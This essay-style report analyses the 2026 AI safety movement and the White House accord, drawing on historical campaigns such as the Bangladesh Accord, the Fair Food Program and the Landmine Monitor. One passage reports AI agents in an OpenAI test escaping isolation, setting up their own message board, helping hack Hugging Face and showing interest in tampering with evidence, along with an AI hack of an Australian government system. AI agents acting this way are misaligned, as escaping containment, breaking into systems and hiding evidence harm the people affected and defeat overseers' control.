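The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that would make slowing down possible later, but it did not call for a pause (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The total passed 1,200 a day later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped to shape the wording (Axios 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

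A letter that a company's own leaders signed and helped write is weak evidence of outside pressure, but it let campaigners quote industry leaders in support of their case.

The executives went further on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published an essay that morning arguing that companies needed to pace development. Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right, Altman agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction that evening. Berkowitz suggested that this might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. Members of Congress were begging the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. The companies made their offer when a law looked more likely,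 as the economic model of crowding out would predict.

Sacks was suspicious for a different reason. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the proposal was either an attempt to get regulation that suited them or an "election-season psyop".

Amodei's plan asked for much more than the accord delivered 17 days later. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) set out its main parts. Outside evaluators would have continuing access to the companies, much like that of employees. The leading developers would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. Countries including China would then try to agree to ban the most dangerous uses, require testing before release and, hardest of all, set a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself.

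The accord omitted the part of the plan closest to what PauseAI wanted, a limit on the pace of development. Executives who had publicly agreed that development should slow down could now point to a signed document that did not require this.

### Campaigning after the accord

Campaigners showed little sign of being reassured by the accord. Within two weeks, Hiscott and Hendrycks announced Team Human, whose demand for an international slowdown went far beyond the accord. Team Human wants governments to track the specialised chips used to build advanced AI and to set up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tells potential supporters that the heads of all four leading companies want a slowdown, and that more than 1,300 of their employees have asked the government to make one possible. The group thus used the executives' September statements to recruit supporters. However,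 it must have been planning its launch before the accord.

Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people on 21 November to a rally for a formal moratorium on advanced AI, which the group called its largest to date. That is about three times the organisers' figure for February. Mills was writing for a small AI news site and did not explain who had counted, so it is more certain that turnout grew than by how much. The rally came two months after the companies' leaders had endorsed slower development and eight weeks after the accord.

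On 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant satirical heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The organisers and demands were different from those of the march two weeks earlier, so the smaller crowd does not show that campaigning had declined. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people worried about misinformation, surveillance, data centres and the use of copyrighted work, as well as democratic control of AI. Few of those concerns have much to do with auditors in American companies.

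This mixture of aims may keep a symbolic agreement from demobilizing the wider coalition. At the February march, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. A safety pledge may satisfy someone who fears extinction but not someone who opposes a data centre. The variety of aims also makes it harder to rally the crowd behind a particular treaty.

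September would be a better baseline than the February march for judging the accord's effect, because interest surged that month. Foot reported on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in recent days. He gave no crowd size for that week's Downing Street protest, so nobody can compare its turnout with that of the November rally. Even if all 1,000 people at that rally had joined in September, they would have been only 5 percent of 20,000 new sign-ups. The rest might have been reassured, busy, living too far away, or never very committed.

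Public opinion strongly favored the campaigners before the accord. Team Human cites a September Data for Progress poll in which 68 percent backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A later poll would need to use the same question and a similar sample to be comparable.

### The effect on officials

A symbolic agreement could also give politicians an excuse not to regulate, whatever campaigners do. On the day of the accord, opponents reportedly blocked a Senate bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. This is the most suggestive evidence that the accord crowded out regulation, since an opponent of the bill could tell colleagues that the companies were already signing up to outside checks.

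But the accord can't have calmed voters within hours, and Trump had said that morning that he would not support restrictions on AI. Without the president's support, the bill might well have failed anyway. To show that the accord mattered, one would need to find senators who had supported the bill or were undecided, and who changed their position because of the accord.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, a draft of which Politico published on 16 October, so it evidently did not regard the accord as final. But The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some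 state laws.

A weak law, like a pledge, can keep a stronger law from passing, and may do so for longer because legislators are reluctant to return to a subject they have just dealt with. Advocates noticed this danger quickly enough to object, and Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Advocates were therefore still reading the details of legislation 17 days after the accord, which matters more at this stage than the size of a march.

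The midterm elections then changed whom campaigners had to persuade. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, after candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, and considered strong legislation much more likely. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

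If the accord gave legislators an excuse to drop the subject, the election five weeks later probably took much of that excuse away. But Democratic supporters of AI regulation may now stop campaigning because they expect the new Congress to handle it. Many Democrats left the movement against the Iraq war after their party won power.

### Broken promises as recruiting material

Some campaigners use companies' broken promises as campaign material. The Do Not Accept website imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. Visitors scroll through statements beginning "You accept that", each followed by a reminder that they don't have to accept it. One of the statements is that "we keep breaking our commitments to making AI safe".

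Under that heading the campaign crosses out Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development that it could not make safe, and shows that the company dropped it in 2026. Visitors can read the original wording and follow a link to the policy. The campaign also prints the grades from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, which gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek an F. The campaign says four of these companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

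Charter 77 used the same method against the Czechoslovak government, and it works only when a promise is specific enough for people to see that it has been broken. Anthropic had published a condition and said what it would do if the condition arose, so anyone could see that it had changed its mind. The Bletchley Declaration would be almost useless here, because a government can hardly break a promise to study risks. The accord's most useful clause for campaigners is probably the one on outside auditors, now that the companies have a deadline of 31 December.

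A list of broken promises can also discourage people, who may see little point in demanding another agreement if they conclude that companies always go back on their word. Do Not Accept seems to anticipate this, because it goes on to argue that Cold War rivals managed to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons. It also lists AI systems escaping human control first, ahead of broken commitments, which suggests that its organisers expect incidents to alarm people more than broken promises do.

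### What else happened in 2026

The year's AI incidents are the strongest alternative explanation for the movement's growth. In July, during an OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board. About 700 of them then helped hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and ran their own code there. One in five showed an interest in tampering with evidence, according to a Reuters report that Do Not Accept quotes. On 23 September, six days before the accord, CNN reported what it called the first known AI hack of a government system, in Australia.

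Coxon's resignation came between the two reports. Foot attributed PauseAI UK's new sign-ups to the stories about rogue agents and the warnings of extinction, and Miller described the change as sudden. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that the Downing Street protesters were responding to an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of human extinction within a decade was more than 10 percent. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) covered another protest two days later. These people were alarmed for reasons other than a broken pledge.

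The incidents make it difficult to tell whether the accord strengthened the movement or harmed it. Without the accord, the September surge might have brought several thousand people to the November rally instead of 1,000. But people often lose interest a few weeks after a shocking story, so turnout might also have been lower without an accord to argue about.

Comparing sign-ups at PauseAI UK and PauseAI US could help to settle whether the accord weakened campaigning, because only one of the two governments brokered it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that weekly sign-ups in the United States fell by 60 percent, from 10,000 in the fortnight before the accord to 4,000 in the fortnight after it, while British sign-ups fell by 40 percent, from 5,000 to 3,000. The ordinary fading of the September news would then explain roughly 40 points of the American fall, and the accord could account for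 up to 20 more. The comparison would probably understate the accord's effect, because British supporters also heard about it, though the American election campaign might skew the result the other way.

The groups would also need to publish how many of September's recruits gave money, wrote to a legislator or came to a meeting by the end of the year. To gauge the effect on officials, a record of each legislator's position on the blocked Senate bill before and after 29 September would be more informative than crowd counts. A poll could ask whether people had heard of the accord and whether they thought the government had AI under control, then ask the same people again after the auditors' deadline passes on 31 December.

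## How have movements kept pushing until commitments were carried out?

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, but nobody has said what will happen if one hires a poor auditor. Campaigners in other fields have often reached this stage, the last of Amenta's four, with a signed promise and fewer active supporters. Susan Marquis, an American policy scholar, warned in a passage reprinted by the Fair Food Program (2022) that at this stage "the advocates and journalists can sometimes turn aside". Some movements have kept going by using pressure that didn't depend on large numbers of supporters, such as a contract, a court or a group of large customers.

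### Turning a pledge into a contract

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Cracks had appeared the day before and the bank and shops downstairs had closed, but factory managers sent the garment workers back in. Western clothing brands already had codes of conduct for their suppliers and paid auditors to check compliance. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017) point out in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* that auditors had visited two of the building's factories shortly before it fell.

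Workers could not enforce the codes themselves. When a labour rights group sued Walmart in California over its code, the company told the court that the code was meant to protect its own reputation, which left the workers with no standing to sue.

Before the disaster, campaigners had tried to replace the codes with a contract. In 2012 two labour rights groups, the Worker Rights Consortium and the Clean Clothes Campaign, worked with Bangladeshi unions on an agreement that would make brands pay for safer buildings. It needed four companies to sign before it took effect, and only two did. Three weeks after the collapse, dozens of brands signed a stronger version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Gap, Walmart and other mostly American companies objected to its binding terms and set up a rival, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in July 2013.

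| | Bangladesh Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Over 200 companies, two global unions and eight Bangladeshi unions | 29 companies |
| Role of unions | Seats on the steering committee | Advice only |
| Largest company contribution | $500,000 a year | $1 million a year |
| Promise to keep buying from Bangladesh | Two years | None |
| Broken promises | Binding arbitration, which courts in the company's home country can enforce | No remedy, except for unpaid fees |
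| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |

Under the Bangladesh Accord, engineers inspected more than 2,000 factories and found over 150,000 hazards, according to the encyclopedia article *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. By mid-2018, the factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards from the first inspections.

IndustriALL and UNI, the two global unions, also used the arbitration clause, bringing cases against two brands in 2016. A tribunal in The Hague unanimously allowed both cases to proceed, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process scores legal win* reported. Both brands settled, and one paid $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

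The binding Bangladesh Accord compares less favourably with the voluntary Alliance than one might expect. The Alliance reported that its factories had made 93 percent of their repairs by the end of 2018, and it had cut off more factories than the Accord although it covered fewer. But Donaghey and Reinecke argue that the Alliance did this well partly because people kept comparing it with the Accord. After American students protested against its lack of worker representatives, it created a labour committee, and it later added a rule against reprisals at that committee's request. A voluntary scheme with no binding rival might have done much less, though there was no such scheme in Bangladesh to compare.

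The contract also had to withstand opposition and be renewed when it expired. It gave Bangladeshi factory owners no say, and an owner it had cut off sued. In 2018 the High Court in Dhaka ordered the Accord's local office to close, which began a long legal fight. In 2020 a new council that included factory owners took over the inspections.

The brands' own obligations nearly lapsed in 2021. Unions and NGOs warned that the new council wasn't ready to replace them, and FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reported a short extension to allow more talks. According to Eastern Eye's *Retailers, unions extend worker safety accord in Bangladesh*, the council had not taken over the power to pursue retailers in their home courts. The unions kept that power by negotiating a new agreement.

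By September 2026, 300 brands, the most so far, had signed the current agreement, now called the International Accord. The Accord says these brands buy from over 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The Alliance, by contrast, closed at the end of 2018.

Some repairs are unfinished. The Daily Star described a factory that caught fire after its managers had asked for extra time to install safety equipment. An earlier statement that appears with International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of Bangladeshi factories have yet to remove all their hazards. The Bangladesh programme ends on 31 December 2026 unless the two sides renew it. In Pakistan, four brands, including Hugo Boss, have said they don't intend to sign again, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*.

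The AI agreements have no counterpart to this. The White House accord requires an auditor, but no contract lets anyone outside the companies take a signatory to arbitration.

### Farmworkers as inspectors

Donaghey and Reinecke found that workers took part in relatively few of the Bangladeshi inspections. A programme on Florida's tomato farms relies much more on workers.

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in southern Florida, had little success in pressing growers directly, because supermarkets and fast-food chains had pushed down the price of tomatoes. In 2001 it began a boycott of Taco Bell, asking the chain to pay one more cent per pound and to make its suppliers follow a code of conduct. Taco Bell's owner agreed in 2005, but the agreement stalled because Florida's tomato growers' association threatened to fine members $100,000 if they passed the extra money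 on to workers. The coalition kept campaigning against other chains, and in 2010 the growers dropped their opposition.

The US Department of Labor's *Example in Action* describes the resulting Fair Food Program, which combines the price premium with a code of conduct and an independent monitor, the Fair Food Standards Council. During paid hours, coalition members teach workers about their rights. Workers can call a complaint line, and the council's auditors interview many workers in the fields. If a farm refuses to correct a serious violation, the council suspends it and the participating companies have to stop buying its tomatoes. The University of Miami School of Law lists 14 of these companies, including Walmart, McDonald's and Burger King.

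Under this arrangement, the penalty comes from buyers the farm cannot ignore. A grower might treat a state inspector's fine as a cost of business, but losing Walmart and McDonald's at once could ruin a season. The Fair Food Program's *2024 SOTP Report* (2025) calls this "market-based enforcement".

By July 2025, buyers in the Fair Food Program had paid over $50 million in premiums, according to the Coalition of Immokalee Workers' *2024 FFP "State of the Program" Report* (2025). ProPublica reports that the program has helped protect hundreds of thousands of workers and resolved thousands of complaints. If 200,000 workers shared the $50 million, they received an average of $250 each over about 14 years. The better conditions, such as shade, safe transport and a working complaint line, are therefore probably worth more to them than the money.

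ProPublica also reports that the programme covers only a tiny fraction of American farms. It needs a few large buyers with brands to protect, and a buyer can refuse to join. Wendy's refused and moved its tomato purchases out of Florida. The coalition has campaigned against the company for more than a decade.

Governments and large companies could likewise refuse to buy AI from a developer whose auditor reports a serious failure. None of the AI agreements includes such a provision. The developers' own employees are the nearest equivalent to the farmworkers, since they are usually the first to notice when a promise is broken.

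### Deadlines and the right to sue

Congress passed the US Clean Air Act in 1970, the year about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day. Earlier air pollution laws had achieved little, and the new one set deadlines for the government itself. Once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed a pollutant as a danger to health, it had 12 months to publish the science and propose a limit, and about three more to finalize the limit. States then had nine months to submit plans for meeting it.

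The Act also let any citizen sue the agency for failing to do something the law required. A judge could order the agency to pay the citizen's legal costs, so small groups could afford to sue.

The EPA accepted that lead was harmful but left it off its list. The deadlines applied only once a pollutant was listed, so the agency could avoid them all. It preferred to reduce the lead in petrol, and argued that it could decide whether to list a pollutant. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a group of environmental lawyers and scientists, sued. In March 1976 a federal judge in New York ruled that the agency had to list a pollutant that met the law's tests, and an appeals court agreed that November. The EPA set a limit of 1.5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air in October 1978, nearly eight years after the Act.

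Lead in American air fell by 98 percent between 1980 and 2014, and the average level in people's blood fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Most of this came from removing lead from petrol, so the air standard accounts for only part of it. But the NRDC had also obtained a court order that forced the EPA to decide on its first petrol rule, in 1973. The right to sue may therefore have done more to reduce lead than the air standard did.

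Deadlines worked only when someone sued to enforce them. From 1980 the law required the EPA to review its limits every five years, but the agency left the lead limit unchanged for three decades. It cut the limit by 90 percent in 2008, after a Missouri environmental group won a court order for the overdue review. Industry could also sue, and lead producers tried unsuccessfully to overturn the original limit. Amenta and colleagues observe that lawsuits have become an increasingly important way for movements to enforce existing laws. A group that relies on lawsuits needs lawyers who will keep working for years after the protests end, though it may not need many protesters.

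California's AI law is the closest counterpart, but only the state's attorney general can sue for its penalties, so a campaign group would have to persuade that office to act. Nobody has legal grounds to sue over missed deadlines in the White House accord.

### The Landmine Monitor

In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It gave members four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their mined land, and required them to report every year. The treaty did not create an inspectorate, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that had just shared the Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, decided to monitor compliance itself.

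The campaign's first *Landmine Monitor*, in 1999, ran to more than 1,000 pages. Researchers, many of whom lived in the countries they covered, collected the same information on every government, including those that had not signed the treaty. They compared official reports with information from deminers, hospitals and journalists. The campaign timed the reports for the treaty members' annual meetings, where diplomats could expect questions about them. The Moscow Helsinki Group had tried something similar with human rights promises, but its members' own government could imprison them.

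Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Belarus, Greece and Turkey all missed their March 2008 deadline, and the reports named them each year. Turkey finished in 2011 and Belarus in 2017, but Greece still had several hundred thousand mines in 2024. In 2013 Yemen admitted that its forces had laid mines in 2011, in breach of the treaty. It promised an investigation but does not seem to have punished anybody.

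The *Landmine Monitor*'s share of these results is hard to estimate, because most of the governments that joined wanted to get rid of their mines anyway. Publicity also has little effect on a government that thinks it needs the weapon. Recorded casualties fell below 3,500 in 2013 but rose above 5,700 in 2023, as wars spread in countries such as Myanmar and Ukraine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared Russia. The treaty allows withdrawal, so researchers could record the departures but not report them as violations.

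Producing the reports is expensive. Much of the money has come from governments, including some that the researchers have to grade. Donors can also lose interest as the public does.

The AI Safety Index and the scoring of the 2023 White House commitments are the closest AI counterparts, but their graders have no yearly reports to check like those under the treaty.

### Local organisation in Mississippi

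The American civil rights movement won its most important national laws in 1964 and 1965. In Mississippi, the coalition that had brought in hundreds of volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer dissolved in 1965. Its organisers were exhausted, and opponents had murdered three people and burned dozens of churches. President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty was offering federal money for local programmes, and white officials who had resisted civil rights often wanted to control that money.

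Andrews (2001), in *Social Movements and Policy Implementation*, asked whether the strength of a local movement affected how poverty programmes were carried out. He defined strength as "movement infrastructure", meaning a movement's organisations, resources and leaders. He compared programmes across Mississippi's counties from 1965 to 1971, then used case studies to trace how activists, their opponents and federal agencies dealt with each other.

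Counties with a stronger movement infrastructure received more money for Community Action Programs, the part of the War on Poverty that was supposed to involve poor people in decisions. The law was the same in every county, so the difference must come from local conditions. Andrews attributes it to local groups' ability to apply for grants, demand places on boards and protest when officials shut them out. The funding difference bears directly on whether a promise is less likely to be kept when a movement declines.

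A comparison of counties can't fully settle the matter, because Black communities with more money, land or independent churches may have found it easier both to build a movement and to win grants. Activists also needed federal officials on their side. In the summer of 1965 the Child Development Group of Mississippi, which civil rights workers had helped to set up, ran preschool classes for about 6,000 children under a federal programme. Mississippi's senators attacked the group, and in 1966 the federal agency running the programme funded a rival group led by white moderates and some established Black leaders. Protests saved only part of the original group's funding.

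The same local strength seems to have had the opposite effect on schools. Communities with sustained activism had much less desegregation in the 1970s. In *Movement–Countermovement Dynamics and the Emergence of New Institutions*, Andrews (2002) studied the private schools that white families created. These schools multiplied between 1969 and 1971, as courts ordered public schools to integrate, and their growth was partly a response to the movement's ability to make demands inside the integrated schools. White families could avoid integrated schools by paying for private ones, but white officials who stayed out of the poverty programmes would have left the money to their opponents.

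Later research suggests that a movement's choice of target matters too. *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes* (Banerjee, Young and Schwartz) examined federal anti-poverty funding in 736 Southern counties and found that disrupting businesses that opposed reform was an effective way to increase that funding. According to *Repression, mobilization, and social policy* (Brown, 2008), repression built into local institutions in Virginia could unite a movement and help it influence poverty programmes.

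Companies carry out AI pledges in their own offices, so there are few local decisions for movements to influence. The closest equivalents are data centre permits and the enforcement of state laws, where a few organised residents can still affect a decision.

### The Hollywood writers' contract

American film and television writers could stop production, a form of pressure that Mississippi's activists mostly lacked. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) asked the studios to limit the use of AI on scripts. According to the guild's list of its demands and the studios' answers as of 1 May, the studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about advances in technology (WGA, 2023). The offer was symbolic, and the guild went on strike on 2 May.

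In August the studios proposed that AI-generated material should not reduce a writer's pay or credit, according to LAist's *WGA says studios are trying to get striking writers to cave*. The guild held out for more, and the strike lasted 148 days. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Members Ratify Contract With Overwhelming 99% Majority, Ending Strike* reported that 8,435 of 8,525 votes favoured the contract.

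| Issue | Guild's demand, May 2023 | Contract of September 2023 | Contract of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | AI can't write or rewrite scripts | Nothing that AI produces counts as a writer's work, and no company can make a writer use AI | Unchanged |
| Adapting AI text | AI can't supply source material | Companies must disclose AI text, and cannot use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit | Unchanged |
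| Training AI on scripts | Forbidden | No agreed ban, but the guild keeps the right to argue that it is illegal | Companies must tell the guild if they license scripts for commercial training, and the guild can ask to discuss payment |

The writers had refused to accept meetings about AI in place of rules, and they won both. The studios had to meet with the guild, and the writers could enforce the new clauses through arbitration. Under one clause, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must treat that person as the first writer and can't pay the lower fee for a rewrite.

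The contract expired on 1 May 2026, giving the guild a second chance to ask for a training ban, but with less bargaining power. According to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks*, 1,319 television writing jobs disappeared between 2023 and 2024, and the guild's health fund needed money urgently. The two sides agreed in three weeks. Companies will put an estimated $280 million more into the fund, while members will pay higher premiums and need higher earnings to qualify.

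The guild kept its 2023 AI protections but won only the right to notice and a discussion about training. The studios argued that licensing scripts to AI companies had not become a real business, citing the collapse of a $1 billion deal between Disney and OpenAI.

In *The WGA Deal's 'Cruelest Cut'* (Low, 2026), the television writer Marc Guggenheim said the guild's bargaining power had rested for at least two decades on its ability to threaten a walkout, which it could not credibly do in 2026. The guild was also dealing with a strike by its own staff in Los Angeles. According to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, it accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one in exchange for health funding. Its next chance to renegotiate comes in 2030, which is a long time to wait to revise rules on AI.

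Participation had also fallen. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* reported 4,738 voters in 2026, 44 percent fewer than in 2023. But only 4,155 had voted on the 2020 contract, so 2023, the strike year, was the exception, and turnout may have returned to normal. The guild kept its staff, dues and arbitrators between votes, so it did not lose the 2023 clauses when turnout fell.

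Actors did better on AI that year without a strike. Their new contract lets producers use a synthetic performer only if it adds "significant additional value" compared with a live actor, and includes an arbitration provision, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that a walkout never seemed likely. The studios may have remembered the actors' strike of 2023, or may have expected these limits to cost them little.

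AI safety campaigners can't stop AI development by going on strike, and only the companies' employees have anything like the writers' power. The accord also has no expiry date, so its signatories never have to ask anyone to renew it.

### Insiders and outsiders

These movements divided the work between people who negotiated with the other side and people who kept up pressure from outside. Reinecke and Donaghey studied how unions and consumer campaigners worked together after Rana Plaza. The unions could sign a contract for the workers but had little influence over shoppers in London or New York. Campaigners, who had no members in the factories, could embarrass brands in front of their customers. The unions therefore signed the Bangladesh Accord as parties, and four campaign groups signed as witnesses.

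IndustriALL and another international federation also told their members to decline seats on the Alliance's new labour committee, because it could only advise. A union that joined would have made the Alliance look more representative without gaining any control over it. The Alliance, a programme led by Walmart, instead recruited unions from a Marxist-Leninist federation and gained some of its legitimacy from them.

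The division between insiders and outsiders has drawbacks for both. The unions won money for repairs in the arbitration settlements of 2017 and 2018, but the settlements kept the two brands' names confidential, so campaigners couldn't tell shoppers which companies had been at fault. In Mississippi, the outsiders lost much of their programme to established leaders who had better relations with the government. Insiders may also think the protesters are endangering a deal, and the protesters may never see what the insiders have prevented.

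The evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have given access are insiders, but they don't belong to the safety movement and can't negotiate for it. An evaluator who led a protest would probably lose that access. Protesters have no access to lose, but they need the evaluators' published reports to know what to protest about.

### Saying in advance what would be enough

The division works better when both groups have agreed on what they want. Because the labour campaigners had written a draft in 2012, they had a text ready for companies to sign when Rana Plaza collapsed. The global unions set a deadline of 15 May 2013, three weeks after the collapse, while the disaster was still in the news. If the drafting had started only after the collapse, brands might have offered a working group instead of signing.

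A stated demand also gives the other side a reason to concede. A company that expects protests to continue whatever it does has little reason to spend money on concessions. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers told Taco Bell what would end the boycott, and ended it when the company agreed. The coalition could safely make that promise because it did not disband. It turned to the next chain, and could have resumed the boycott if Taco Bell's owner had broken its word.

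Publishing demands in advance also helps a movement's own members judge the result. The writers' guild had published its demands beside the studios' answers before the strike, so its members could see in September 2023 that the contract fell short on AI training. They approved it knowing what they had given up. Before the deadline, AI groups could likewise publish their demands for the accord's auditors, stating whom a company may not hire, what the auditor must make public and what should happen when controls fail.

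A firm standard can also lose a movement an important signature. In 1997 the landmine campaign wanted a treaty with no exceptions, reservations or loopholes. The United States asked for an exception for the mines protecting South Korea, and stayed out when the other governments refused. The campaigners got a clear rule that researchers could check, but Russia and China stayed out too. The ban still helps farmers in Cambodia without those countries. A limit on AI development that left out the United States or China would achieve much less, so campaigners for an AI treaty have more reason to decide beforehand which demands they could give up.
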